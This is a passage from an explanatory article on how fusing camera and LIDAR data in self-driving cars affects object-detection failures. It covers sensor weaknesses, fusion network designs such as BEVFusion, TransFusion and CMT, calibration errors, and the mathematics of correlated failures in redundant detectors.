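# How fusing camera and LIDAR data affects object-detection failures in self-driving cars

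## What cameras and LIDAR measure, and how a detection becomes a driving decision

Self-driving cars detect other road users with sensors and neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from large sets of labelled examples. Two of the main sensors are the camera and LIDAR, which times laser pulses to measure the distance to surrounding surfaces. Many cars carry both. Engineers call each type of sensor data a modality, and sensor fusion means combining the data into a single picture of the car's surroundings. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu et al., 2022) already described fusion as the de facto standard for 3D object detection, the task of identifying each road user's class and drawing a box in space that gives its position, size and heading. Companies that operate driverless cars still disagree about whether a car needs fusion,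 partly because of money but first because of what the two sensors physically measure.

### What each sensor records

A camera is a passive sensor that records the light reaching it as a grid of pixels, each holding the brightness of red, green and blue light from one direction. This is enough to read a road sign or tell a red traffic light from a green one, but it doesn't directly measure distance. A child ten metres away and an adult eighteen metres away can fill the same patch of the image, so software has to infer depth from cues such as apparent size and perspective, or from how the scene shifts between images. Tesla, which relies on cameras alone, says on its *AI & Robotics* page that some of its networks estimate depth from each camera's images, while others use video from all the cameras to place 3D objects in a top-down view.

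A LIDAR fires a laser pulse, waits for the reflection and calculates the distance as half the delay multiplied by the speed of light. A pulse that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres, so the surface is 30 metres away. Each scan combines many thousands of these measurements into a set of 3D points called a point cloud. The point cloud records shape and position but not colour, so it doesn't show which lamp of a traffic light is lit.

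LIDAR points thin out quickly with distance. If a LIDAR's beams are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions, neighbouring beams land about 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres, and roughly 170 of them hit a pedestrian half a metre wide and 1.7 metres tall. At 100 metres the gap is 35 centimetres and only about seven beams hit. A high-resolution camera may still capture a usable image of the pedestrian at that distance, which is one reason to use both sensors.

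Many cars also have radar, which works roughly like LIDAR but uses radio waves instead of light. It measures distance and speed well but shape less well.

### What degrades them

Cameras perform worse in low light, in glare, and when something obscures the view. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that Tesla's camera performance "degrades significantly" in glare and in airborne obscurants such as fog and dust. Objects are hardest to detect in the dark when they resemble their background. Until October 2026, Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin stopped running at 10 p.m. When the company moved the limit to 11 p.m., its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the main remaining problem was pets that are hard to see at night, "grey kittens on grey tarmac". Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk explains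 why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* that LIDAR works the same at night as during the day.

Dirt is a more ordinary problem. Mud reaches cameras easily because they usually sit lower on the vehicle than a roof-mounted LIDAR, to cover the area close to the car that the roof blocks from the laser. In its February 2026 description of its newest sensors, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, lists raindrops, road grime and ice as problems for conventional car cameras. Waymo fits cleaning systems to its own cameras.

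LIDAR has different weaknesses. Raindrops, snowflakes and dust scatter its pulses, so the sensor receives some light from the weather and less from the road. This shortens the sensor's useful range long before it blinds it. Musk was right that weather scatters the light, but he went too far in saying this is why Waymo's cars stop working in any heavy precipitation. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025) reproduced his remarks, and Electrek answered them with a video of a Waymo car driving itself through heavy rain. Waymo's engineers evidently regard scatter as a real problem, since they say they redesigned the LIDAR to penetrate weather, cope with heavy road spray on freeways and avoid distorted point clouds near highly reflective signs.

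LIDAR can also miss dark or wet surfaces. It detects a surface only if enough laser light returns. Black paint reflects little of that light, and a film of water can reflect much of the rest away from the sensor. Yu and colleagues show a scan from a commercial self-driving system on a rainy day in which a white car has a normal set of points and the black car beside it has almost none. A camera would have no special difficulty detecting that black car in daylight.

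Cameras and LIDAR often fail in different conditions, which is the intuition behind fusing them. But fog scatters both visible light and laser light, so it can weaken both sensors at once. Radar works much better in fog because its wavelength is far longer than the width of a fog droplet.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brakes

At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard engineering, showed videos of the company's cars avoiding pedestrians. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) describes two of them. In one, LIDAR detected people about to jump into the road when the cameras had not. In the other, a woman was preparing to walk around a stopped bus into the car's path. Each time, the car stopped or steered away. Companies pick their best clips for talks, so these two don't show how often LIDAR makes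 the difference, but the bus clip is a good example of how a detection becomes a driving decision.

In the first stage, *sensing*, a camera captures light from her coat, and a few laser pulses bounce off her shoulder and leg as they emerge from behind the bus. The car's computer timestamps each image and scan, and uses calibration data, the measured position and angle of every sensor, to put both into one frame of reference. A bumpy road can shift a camera slightly and misalign the two.

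*Detection* turns these data into boxes that give each object's type, distance, size and orientation. The detector attaches a confidence score to each box, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold chosen by the developers. If a real object, such as a pedestrian, is left without a box, the result is a miss, or false negative. If the software produces a box where there is nothing, perhaps because of a reflection or a patch of spray, the result is a false alarm, or false positive. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, which can also be dangerous because they can make a car brake hard in front of a following truck.

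*Tracking* links one person's boxes from successive moments into a single record with a path and a speed. If the detector misses her in one frame, the software can still predict that she is near where she was a tenth of a second ago. Tracking can do little if the detector never found her.

*Prediction* estimates where she may go next. She may stop at the edge of the bus or keep walking. *Planning* weighs those possibilities against the car's route and selects a path and a speed. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), separate software in its system then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Finally, *braking* turns the chosen speed into pressure on the brake discs.

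Even a short delay in detection can cause a collision. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which is firm braking on dry asphalt, needs about 16 metres to stop. If the woman steps out 20 metres ahead and the system reacts at once, the car stops 4 metres short of her. If the detector takes half a second longer to find her, the car travels another 7 metres before it begins to slow, and hits her at about 22 km/h. A test that checked only whether the detector found her would still record a success.

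Few current systems run the six steps as separate programs in sequence. Waymo says it has merged many specialised modules into fewer, larger models. The Chinese business site Huxiu, in *方向盘消失之后* (2026), describes Tesla's system as end-to-end, meaning that a network turns camera images into driving commands without engineers specifying every step in between. The six steps are still useful as a list of tasks that must be done and places where errors can enter.

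### Where in the chain the data meet

Fusion can happen at several points, and the choice affects how a broken sensor changes the result. Yu and colleagues sort fusion methods into three groups.

Early fusion adds image information to the LIDAR points before one network processes them. The software projects each LIDAR point onto the camera image and attaches the image information at that spot to the point.

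In deep fusion, a single network processes each sensor's data in separate layers, merges the learned features, and then outputs the detections. Many of these networks merge the features on a top-down grid of the ground around the car. The next section explains how such a network works.

Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and merges their final lists of boxes. If one sensor fails, the other sensor's detector is unaffected. However, developers must maintain several modules, which are hard to train jointly because the merging step is usually a fixed rule that standard training methods cannot adjust.

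### Who supervises the car

The consequences of a missed detection also depend on whether a human is supervising the car. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises it constantly. At Level 4, it drives without supervision within set limits, such as a mapped city area or certain weather. If the software misses the woman at the bus, a driver in a Level 2 car who sees her can brake, but a passenger in the back of a Level 4 taxi cannot.

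Waymo's cars are Level 4, and Božović (2026) uses them as an example of that level in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*. Tesla now has both a driver-assistance system and driverless taxis. NHTSA classes its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software as driver assistance, and Su Yang (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, reports 1.74 million active subscriptions to the supervised version in the third quarter of 2026. Su also reports that Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, its purpose-built driverless taxi, on September 3, and that its taxis had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver by the end of that month. It is disputed whether supervised FSD can develop into a driverless system, and Waymo calls that route a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*).

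### Who uses which sensors, and why

Tesla is the main company relying on cameras alone. It began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and the Cybercab has no LIDAR. Almost all the other major robotaxi companies combine sensors, according to Contrary Research (2025), an investor's research arm, which calls Tesla an outlier. Waymo is the largest of them in the United States. The sixth-generation system it announced in 2024 has 13 cameras, 4 LIDARs and 6 radars, with overlapping views out to 500 metres. By November 2026 Waymo was selling more than 500,000 rides a week in 15 cities, according to NetEase Tech's *自动驾驶，还没有赢家* (2026). In China, Baidu has invested heavily in fusion, according to Electrek. A video post by 奇闻风向标 (2026), *特斯拉Robotaxi纯视觉路线对比友商多传感器融合，优劣势分析*, lists Pony.ai and WeRide alongside Baidu's Apollo Go service as users of sensor fusion, though it is a weak source.

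Waymo says it combines sensors because each covers for the others. LIDAR gives the geometry, cameras give the meaning of signs and lights, and radar gives speed and works through rain and fog. Together, the company says, they form a view that "no single sensor can replicate". Thirumalai called LIDAR and radar "an additional safety net". Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are good evidence that a fused system can drive. They don't quite settle the matter, though the company says they do, because every mile came from cars with the full set of sensors, with no camera-only cars for comparison.

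Tesla's most straightforward argument against LIDAR is cost. In 2019 Musk called LIDAR "a fool's errand" and said the sensors were expensive and unnecessary. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* notes that exact prices are commercially sensitive but that cameras are certainly cheaper, which matters if a service needs millions of vehicles. Huxiu puts the Cybercab at $23,000 to $25,000. Waymo replies that LIDAR prices have fallen sharply and that its newest system uses less than half as many cameras as the previous one.

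Musk's second argument is that engineers designed roads for drivers who use eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. His third is that ambiguity between sensors adds risk. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in 2025. The section on redundancy discusses this problem. In private messages from 2021 that Electrek published, however, Musk granted that cameras with high-resolution radar would beat cameras alone, though he said that no such radar existed.

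### Three claims about fusion

Arguments for fusion usually contain three claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence, but both companies talk about safety as a single quantity.

One claim is that fusion detects more objects. Researchers test this by running the detector on recorded drives in which people have labelled every road user, then measuring how many it finds and how accurately it locates them. Most of the labelled objects pose no danger, so a detector can improve its score by finding more distant parked cars and still miss a pedestrian at risk, such as the woman at the bus.

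Another claim is that fusion fails less often. The failure rate should include only misses and false alarms that could endanger somebody, per hour or per kilometre of driving. Such failures are rare in a good system, so a few hours of recorded data contain too few to measure the rate. The rate also depends heavily on whether the two sensors tend to fail together, as they do in fog.

The last claim is that cars using fusion crash less, but these cars differ from others in more than their sensors. Waymo also uses detailed maps and its own planner, and it chooses where to operate. Any of these could lower its crash rate. Thirumalai, who has good reason to want a favourable comparison, told the Las Vegas audience that Waymo's system cannot be compared statistically with another company's because comparable safety metrics do not exist.

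## How a deep fusion network combines images and point clouds

A car's camera and LIDAR sit in different places and point in slightly different directions, so a fusion network has to match the pixels and laser points that show the same object before it can combine an image with a point cloud. Networks differ in how strictly they match pixels to points, which should largely determine which faults make them fail.

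### Placing a laser point in an image

Two matrices are used to match a LIDAR point to a camera pixel. The extrinsic matrix, T, holds the rotation and shift between the sensors, and converts a position from the LIDAR's axes to the camera's. The intrinsic matrix, K, holds the camera's focal length in pixels and the pixel at the centre of its view. Multiplying a laser point by T and then by K gives three numbers. The third is the point's distance straight ahead of the camera, and dividing the first two by it gives the column and row of the matching pixel.

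Cameras and LIDAR conventionally use different axes. In KITTI, an older public dataset of recorded drives, the LIDAR's axes point forward, left and up, while the camera's point right, down and forward, according to *kitti util*, a code file for reading the dataset.

Take again the woman stepping out from behind the bus, and suppose a laser pulse hits her coat. The spot is 20 metres ahead of the LIDAR, 2 metres to its right and 0.8 metres below it, so its coordinates are (20, −2, −0.8). The camera sits 8 centimetres below the LIDAR and 27 centimetres in front of it, facing the same way. It has a focal length of 720 pixels, and the centre of its view is at column 610, row 173. These figures are close to those of the KITTI car. The matrices are then:

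```
    | 720    0   610 |         | 0  -1   0    0    |
K = |   0  720   173 |     T = | 0   0  -1  -0.08  |
    |   0    0     1 |         | 1   0   0  -0.27  |
```

Multiplying T by (20, −2, −0.8, 1) gives (2, 0.72, 19.73), so the spot is 2 metres to the right of the camera, 72 centimetres below it and 19.73 metres ahead. It falls in column 610 + 720 × 2 / 19.73 = 683 and row 173 + 720 × 0.72 / 19.73 = 199 of the image, where the pixel shows her coat.

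The calculation doesn't work in reverse, because each pixel matches a whole line of points in space running out from the lens. The network must get the missing distance another way, and the main designs differ in how they do this.

Matching is also harder when the laser scan and the photograph are taken at different times. In nuScenes, a newer dataset of 1,000 drives of 20 seconds each, recorded with six cameras and one LIDAR, the sensors run at different frequencies. When converting between the two sensor positions, the software therefore adds a step to account for how far the car moved between the scan and the photograph. At 50 km/h, a car moves 70 centimetres in a twentieth of a second. The step doesn't account for the movement of other objects, so a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second still ends up 25 centimetres out of place in that time.

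### How far a small error moves the match

If the rotation in the extrinsic matrix is wrong by 1 degree, a point 50 metres away shifts sideways by 50 × tan(1°), or about 0.87 metres. That is about half the width of a car, so a laser point from the middle of a car's boot would land on or just past the car's edge in the image.

The rotation error shifts a point by about 13 pixels in the image at any distance, but objects look smaller the farther away they are. A person half a metre wide fills 36 pixel columns at 10 metres, so a point at the centre of her body still lands on her. At 20 metres she fills 18 columns and the point lands just beside her. At 50 metres she fills only seven, and the point misses her by more than her own width. An error in a sensor's measured position causes a smaller shift as distance grows. A 5-centimetre error moves the point by about two pixels at 20 metres and by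 less than one at 50. Rotation is therefore the bigger worry for distant objects, where a camera is supposed to help most.

According to *Improvement on LiDAR-Camera Calibration Using Square Targets* (2025), rotation errors of one to a few degrees are common when engineers first mount the sensors. Calibration has to remove these errors, but it doesn't remove them permanently. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) points out that developers typically estimate the extrinsic matrix once and then treat it as a constant, even though vibration and repeated heating and cooling move the sensors. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which calibration drifted by 0.5 to 2 degrees in deployed systems.

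One remedy is to recalibrate while driving. *RLCNet* (2025) describes a network that re-estimates the alignment of LIDAR, radar and camera from live data, with mean errors below 0.25 degrees and 1.5 centimetres. An error of 0.25 degrees shifts a point 50 metres away by about 22 centimetres, which is less than a pedestrian's width.

Recalibration of this kind aligns the sensors with each other, but both can still be misaligned with the vehicle. If a knock turns the LIDAR by 1 degree and the software adjusts the camera's matrix to match, the fused boxes will be sharp and consistent, but a car 50 metres ahead will still appear 0.87 metres to one side, perhaps straddling a lane line. *FlowCalib* (2026) checks the LIDAR's alignment with the vehicle without a second sensor, using how the points from stationary objects appear to move as the vehicle drives.

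### Early designs and what they lost

The first widely cited fusion networks used this projection directly. *Multi-View 3D Object Detection Network for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2016) introduced MV3D, which flattens the point cloud into a top-down map with cells 10 centimetres wide. Each cell holds the height, reflected brightness and density of its points. MV3D proposes candidate boxes from this map, then projects each box onto the map, a front view of the point cloud and the camera image, and extracts the features inside the box in each view.

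Chen and colleagues compared early and late fusion of those features with a scheme of their own, deep fusion, which joins the views again after every layer. If H stands for one layer of the network, the features after layer l are:

f(l) = average of H_top(f(l−1)), H_front(f(l−1)) and H_image(f(l−1))

Researchers now use "deep fusion" more loosely, for any merging of learned features inside one network. MV3D's weak point comes before the merging, because all its candidate boxes come from the LIDAR map. If an object leaves no usable trace in that map, the network never uses the matching part of the image to detect it.

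PointPainting (Vora, Lang and colleagues, 2019) is a clear case of early fusion. A network first classifies every pixel in the image, and PointPainting attaches the matching pixel's scores to each laser point. With KITTI's classes, the point on the woman's coat might gain scores of 0.01 for car, 0.95 for pedestrian, 0.03 for cyclist and 0.01 for background. An ordinary LIDAR detector then processes the "painted" points. *PointPainting* illustrates the benefit with a pedestrian and a pole 25 metres away, which look almost the same in the point cloud but not in the photograph.

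Painting depends entirely on an accurate projection. With a 1-degree error, the woman's points can get the scores of the road beside her, while points on the bus get hers. Painting also uses the camera only where a laser point lands. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) calculated in *BEVFusion* that with a typical 32-beam LIDAR, only about 5% of the camera's features match any point, and the network discards the rest. A distant person with two laser points on her gets two pixels' worth of image information, no matter how sharp the photograph is.

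### Merging on a grid: BEVFusion

Liu and colleagues designed their network, BEVFusion, to keep the whole image. It converts the data from both sensors into the same format, a top-down grid of the ground around the car, and merges them there. The network has five stages.

The network first encodes the point cloud by dividing space into small boxes called voxels, 7.5 centimetres wide for detection. Its layers turn the points in each voxel into a list of numbers, called features, and combine neighbouring voxels so that the features describe shapes, such as the corner of a vehicle. The network then flattens the features along the vertical axis. Because LIDAR measures distance directly, every feature is already in the right place on the ground.

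In the second stage, an image network converts each of the six camera images into a smaller map of 32 by 88 cells. Each cell holds features that describe what that part of the image shows.

In the third stage, the network estimates the distances that the images lack. For each image cell, it predicts a probability for each of 118 possible depths, from 1 to 60 metres in half-metre steps. It then places a copy of the cell's features at each depth along the line of sight, scaled by that depth's probability. If a cell shows the woman's coat and the network assigns a probability of 60% to 20 metres and 30% to 20.5 metres, the copies at those two depths get 90% of the total weight and the other 116 copies together get the remaining 10%. The six cameras together produce about two million of these points per moment, roughly a hundred times as many as the point cloud contains.

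The fourth stage places the camera points on the ground grid, whose cells are 40 centimetres wide, and adds up everything that falls in each cell. This took over 500 milliseconds in existing software. Liu and colleagues cut it to 12, partly by working out in advance which cell each camera point falls into, since that changes only if the calibration does.

Finally, the network merges the two maps by concatenating the LIDAR and camera features for each cell into one longer list. A few convolutional layers combine each cell with its neighbours to compensate for small errors in where features were placed. The detection head then produces a heatmap for each class of object, with peaks where the centres of objects seem to be, and predicts the size, heading and speed of the object at each peak.

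The predicted depth is a weak point in this process. An image feature placed at 42 metres instead of 40 lands five grid cells away from the LIDAR features of the same object, too far for a few layers to correct easily. Liu and colleagues left training the depth prediction against true distances for later work, so the network learned depth only insofar as it improved the final boxes.

Fusion also depends on accurate calibration. A 1-degree calibration error moves a camera feature at 50 metres by two grid cells, and the network doesn't detect the shift because the software calculated the cell positions in advance. In *MultiCorrupt*, Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested five fusion networks on deliberately damaged data and also concluded that BEVFusion's early reliance on projection matrices makes it particularly sensitive to misalignment.

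The effect of losing a whole sensor is less clear. BEVFusion builds its camera map without LIDAR data, so in principle it can still build that map if the LIDAR fails. But the later layers were trained on both maps together, so they have had no training with an empty map unless the developers included such cases.

### Merging through object queries

The other main family of networks drops the shared grid, or relies on it less, and works from candidate objects. Each candidate is represented by an *object query*, a list of numbers that the network refines until it describes either a real object or nothing. The technique comes from transformers, the type of network used in modern language models.

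A query collects information through *attention*. The network compares the query, q, with a key, k, for every available piece of sensor data, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds the weighted data to the query. The weight for piece i is

exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all the pieces, so that the weights add up to 1. A pedestrian's query can thus put most of its weight on the few pixels that show her. Nobody specifies the match between a laser point and a pixel in advance. This makes the design more tolerant of misalignment than painting, because a query can give weight to pixels a little to the side of where the calibration places them.

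Bai, Hu and colleagues (2022) say their network, **TransFusion**, was the first to apply this to LIDAR and cameras. It encodes the point cloud as a top-down map and produces a heatmap from it, much as BEVFusion's detection head does. The highest peaks become the queries. A first layer of attention over the LIDAR map turns each query into an initial box before the network uses any image.

A second layer adds the camera data. The software uses the calibration to project the centre of each initial box into the matching camera image, and the query attends to the image features around that point. A mask reduces the attention given to more distant features by multiplying each weight by exp(−s²/σr²), where s is the distance in the image from the projected centre, r is the radius of a circle around the projected box and σ sets how quickly the mask fades. The network then outputs a corrected class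 and box.

Calibration therefore determines only where a query starts searching. Bai and colleagues tested this by shifting the sensors a metre out of alignment in software. TransFusion lost 0.49 points of mean average precision (mAP), while a version that attached image features to laser points lost 2.85. mAP scores detection accuracy from 0 to 100. They moved the sensors sideways but didn't rotate them, and rotation is the misalignment that most harms detection of distant objects.

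TransFusion is vulnerable to LIDAR failure because it starts with the LIDAR data. If the cameras fail, it still has its initial boxes, but without LIDAR it has no peaks, no queries and no boxes, even if all six cameras work. The same weakness can affect single objects. On a sample of nuScenes, *DepthFusion* (Ji, Yang and Zhang, 2025) reports an average of 164 laser points per object within 10 metres of the car and fewer than one per object between 30 and 50 metres, so many objects had none. An object without points is unlikely to produce a peak, as is a black car in the rain.

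Bai and colleagues foresaw this and added a second heatmap that includes the images. To build it, the network compresses each image vertically into a single row and uses attention to spread that row's features across the ground map. The second heatmap helps detect objects with few LIDAR points, but it can only supplement the LIDAR, because LIDAR features guide the attention and the network averages the result with the LIDAR-only heatmap.

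**CMT**, introduced in *Cross Modal Transformer* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), treats the sensors more equally. It turns each cell of the image maps and the LIDAR map into a small piece of data called a token, and puts all the tokens into a single pool. Its queries start as points spread through the space around the car, rather than coming from a LIDAR heatmap, and training improves their positions. Every query attends to the whole pool at once, and six such layers in a row refine it into a box.

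A pool of tokens has no built-in geometry, so each token needs a label for its position. A LIDAR token's label comes from its position on the ground map. For an image token, the software takes points at d different depths along the line of sight and converts them into the LIDAR's coordinates using the inverse of K and the transformation between the sensors. A small network then compresses these points into the label. Because the label describes the whole line, CMT never has to choose a single depth for a pixel. The attention layers determine which part of the line matters, for instance because LIDAR tokens on the same line show an object there.

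CMT still depends on calibration. The position labels on its image tokens are computed from the calibration matrices, so a 1-degree error gives every image token a slightly wrong bearing. Attention can tolerate some of this error, since a query doesn't need an exact match. Losing the LIDAR is a greater threat. CMT's architecture allows it to work with cameras alone, but ordinary training does little to teach it how, because point clouds always supply accurate distances and the network comes to rely on them. After ordinary training, CMT's mAP with only the cameras was zero.

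**SparseFusion** runs a LIDAR detector and a camera detector in parallel. In the version described by Xie, Xu and colleagues (2023), each detector produces 200 candidates. The software uses the calibration matrices to convert the camera's candidate boxes into the LIDAR's coordinates, then puts all 400 candidates into one list. A last layer, in which every candidate attends to every other, determines the final classes and boxes. Training optimizes each detector's own predictions as well as the combined ones.

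SparseFusion looks like late fusion with a trainable final stage, but its camera and LIDAR branches share data before either detector runs. The network projects the laser points into the images to give the camera branch depth, and adds image features to the LIDAR map to help it tell, say, a standing person from a tree trunk. Xie and colleagues added these exchanges because they found that each sensor's weaknesses spoiled the merged result. The camera branch scored 41.5 mAP with this help, compared with 31.3 for a separate camera-only detector, so much of its apparent accuracy comes from the LIDAR. Beemelmanns and colleagues therefore overstate the branches' independence when they attribute SparseFusion's resistance to damaged data to branches that "basically perform detection independently from each other". A scan corrupted by spray would reach both branches, and so would a calibration error.

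The design of the last layer can also greatly affect how a network responds when a sensor goes wrong, even if its benchmark score barely changes. Xie and colleagues tried a version in which the LIDAR candidates could draw on the camera candidates but not the reverse. It scored nearly as well, but it relied so heavily on the LIDAR branch that the camera could no longer make up for the LIDAR's weaknesses.

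### Why not keep the detectors separate?

Pure late fusion avoids most of these dependencies because its detectors share no features. CLOCs, the example used by both Beemelmanns et al. and Ji et al., pairs the image detector's 2D boxes with the LIDAR detector's 3D boxes and adjusts the confidence scores accordingly. Engineers can also test each detector separately to see which one failed.

However, the fixed merging rule makes the two detectors difficult to train together. Training measures the error in the final output and calculates, working backwards through every step, how to change each of the network's weights slightly to reduce it. A rule such as "join two boxes if they overlap by more than half" blocks this calculation because a slight change in a weight usually doesn't affect whether the boxes are joined. Each detector therefore learns to reduce its own errors, but not to concentrate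 on the objects that the other tends to miss.

Separate detectors also discard information before their results are merged. Suppose the LIDAR detector gives a faint cluster of points a 30% chance of being a person, and the camera detector gives 30% to a dark shape in the same place. If each detector discards everything below 50%, the merging step receives nothing. A deep fusion network still has both faint signals when it makes its prediction, and it can learn that together they usually mean a person. Lowering the separate detectors' thresholds would also keep both signals, but it usually causes more false alarms.

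Deep fusion's two advantages and its main weakness all come from mixing the sensors' features. Most later methods are designed to keep this mixing while limiting the damage from one bad sensor.

### Hiding a sensor during training

The simplest remedy changes the training but not the network. In *masked-modal training*, developers sometimes hide one sensor's data at random. Yan and colleagues trained CMT this way, showing the network only camera data with 25% probability, only LIDAR data with 25% probability, and both otherwise, while keeping the correct boxes the same. Because the LIDAR data was sometimes missing, the network had to learn to find objects and judge their distance from images alone, using the same weights that it uses for fusion.

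MV3D used this idea before CMT. In half of its training steps, it used only one of its three views, chosen at random, so it trained on the image alone in about one step in six. In the other half, it dropped individual connections between views. Chen and colleagues did this to keep the network from depending too much on any one path. This training couldn't prepare MV3D for losing its LIDAR, because the candidate boxes always came from the point cloud.

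The method raised CMT's camera-only mAP from zero to 38.3 and slightly improved its score with both sensors working. The method requires a network that can detect objects from either sensor alone. BEVFusion can do this, but TransFusion can't, because hiding the LIDAR leaves it with no queries to train.

*Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding* (2024) argues that CMT still extracts too little geometry from the cameras. It proposes a decoder that learns to detect objects from each sensor separately, and another module then combines the results.

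A more basic limit is that masking prepares the network for missing data, while on the road data are more often present but wrong. A dead sensor's tokens are missing or blank. A LIDAR in heavy spray still produces a full set of tokens, but some describe droplets, and a camera that has slipped by 1 degree produces clear images with the wrong position labels. Tests in *CCF* (2026) on rain, night-time and a different city give some support to this concern, because hiding a whole sensor during training brought only limited gains. Masking parts of both sensors' data in a complementary pattern, either a regular grid or random, worked better, probably because it trained the network to fill local gaps in one sensor's data with the other's.

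### Weighting the sensors by reliability

Recent designs also estimate how much to rely on each sensor while the car is driving. The crudest signal for this estimate is distance, which doesn't indicate whether the camera lens is dirty. DepthFusion, a 2025 network by Ji and colleagues, adds a code for distance to its attention layers so that it can learn to use the images more where laser points are scarce.

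*Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues, 2025) describes ReliFusion, a network that scores the reliability of each sensor's data. In training, the network receives matching pairs of LIDAR and camera data along with pairs that its developers have corrupted. It learns to give intact pairs similar internal codes and corrupted pairs dissimilar ones. It then uses these codes to compute a score between 0 and 1 for each sensor and multiplies that sensor's contribution by the score.

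A single score per sensor is a blunt tool, because one sensor can be good in one direction and bad in another. Low sun may blind the front camera and leave the side cameras untouched. Narayanan and colleagues' MambaFusion therefore sets the weights separately for each cell of the ground grid. A small network takes in the density of laser points, the uncertainty of the camera's depth, the distance and a few other signals, and outputs a gate g between 0 and 1. The network also predicts a variance, σ², for each sensor's features, which is high where it expects them to be unreliable. The camera's share of the merged result is

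(g/σ²_camera) / (g/σ²_camera + (1 − g)/σ²_LIDAR)

When g is 0.5 and the camera variance is four times the LIDAR variance, the camera contributes 20% and the LIDAR 80%. MambaFusion also has a module that learns to realign the two maps when the calibration has drifted.

SARFusion (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) has three branches that can each turn a query into a box, one using only camera tokens, one only LIDAR tokens, and one both. A router picks a branch for each query based on the sensor data immediately around the query and a summary of the whole scene. SARFusion learns to produce this summary by matching sensor data with short text descriptions of conditions such as weather and time of day. The router might send a distant pedestrian to the camera branch and a nearby van in the same scene to the LIDAR branch.

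To train the router, Zhao and colleagues degrade or drop one sensor's data and teach the router to choose the branch that uses the other sensor. The router learns to choose the fusion branch when both sensors are in good condition. The camera and LIDAR branches give SARFusion isolation close to that of late fusion, and the system keeps learned fusion because developers train all three branches and the router on the same objects.

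Detection now depends on the router choosing the right branch. Like the detectors it supervises, the router may misjudge faults it wasn't trained on, and it was trained only on faults that its developers thought to simulate. It also estimates the sensors' reliability from their own data. Fog leaves traces in that data that a network can learn to recognise, but a camera that has turned by 1 degree still produces clear images, so the router could detect the error only from the mismatch between the images and the point cloud. If it picks the wrong branch, it excludes the data from the working sensor, whereas simple concatenation would have let at least some of that sensor's information reach the output.

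## What redundancy can and cannot do for failure rates

Suppose a camera detector and a separate LIDAR detector each miss one dangerous object in 10,000. If the car brakes whenever either detects something, it fails only when both miss the same object. Multiplying the two rates gives one failure in 100 million objects. This calculation is the main reason to expect two kinds of sensor to be much safer than one, but it is valid only if the detectors fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other.

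### The joint failure probability

A short formula shows what happens when they don't. Let X equal 1 when the camera detector misses an object and 0 when it finds it, and let Y do the same for the LIDAR detector. Each has an average of p, the miss rate. The product XY equals 1 only when both detectors miss, so its average is the probability of a joint miss. The covariance of X and Y is the average of XY minus the product of the two averages, or P(both miss) − p². Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the error correlation, ρ. A quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

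ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

and therefore

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

The p² is the joint miss rate under independence, and the rest is the penalty for failing together. With p at 1 in 10,000, even a small correlation is costly:

| Error correlation (ρ) | Both detectors miss | Improvement over one detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000-fold |
| 0.01 | 1 in 990,000 | 99-fold |
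| 0.6 | 1 in 16,700 | 1.7-fold |

Dividing the formula by p gives p + ρ(1 − p), the chance that the LIDAR detector misses an object that the camera detector has missed. When p is tiny, this is close to ρ. Adding the second detector therefore can't reduce the miss rate by more than a factor of 1/ρ, however good the two detectors become.

### Common causes

Two sensors can fail together even if neither affects the other. Suppose one driving situation in 1,000 happens in dense fog, where each detector misses 10% of objects, and that neither ever misses anything in clear air. Each detector's overall miss rate is then 1 in 10,000. Even if the two fail independently of each other within the fog, both miss 1% of the objects there, or 1 in 100,000 overall. The correlation between their misses is 0.1, and adding the second detector improves the miss rate 10-fold, instead of the 10,000-fold it would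 if their misses were independent overall. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one condition makes redundant parts fail together.

According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of sensor faults, treating sensor failures as independent works reasonably well when a condition affects one sensor, as when sunlight blinds a camera but radar still measures distance. It can break down when software freezes or delays the data before fusion. It can also break down when bad weather coincides with a worn or displaced sensor. The symptoms may then look like ordinary clutter, so fusion can turn them into false or misplaced objects, and fault detectors built to recognise one fault at a time may miss them.

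Separate detectors can also share a clock, a computer, a power supply or calibration data. If a fault in a shared part makes both detectors fail once in a million situations, the car's failure rate can't be lower than that. Shared training data can make both fail too, though less obviously. If no labelled drive includes a person lying in the road, both networks may fail to recognise one.

### How often neural networks make the same mistakes

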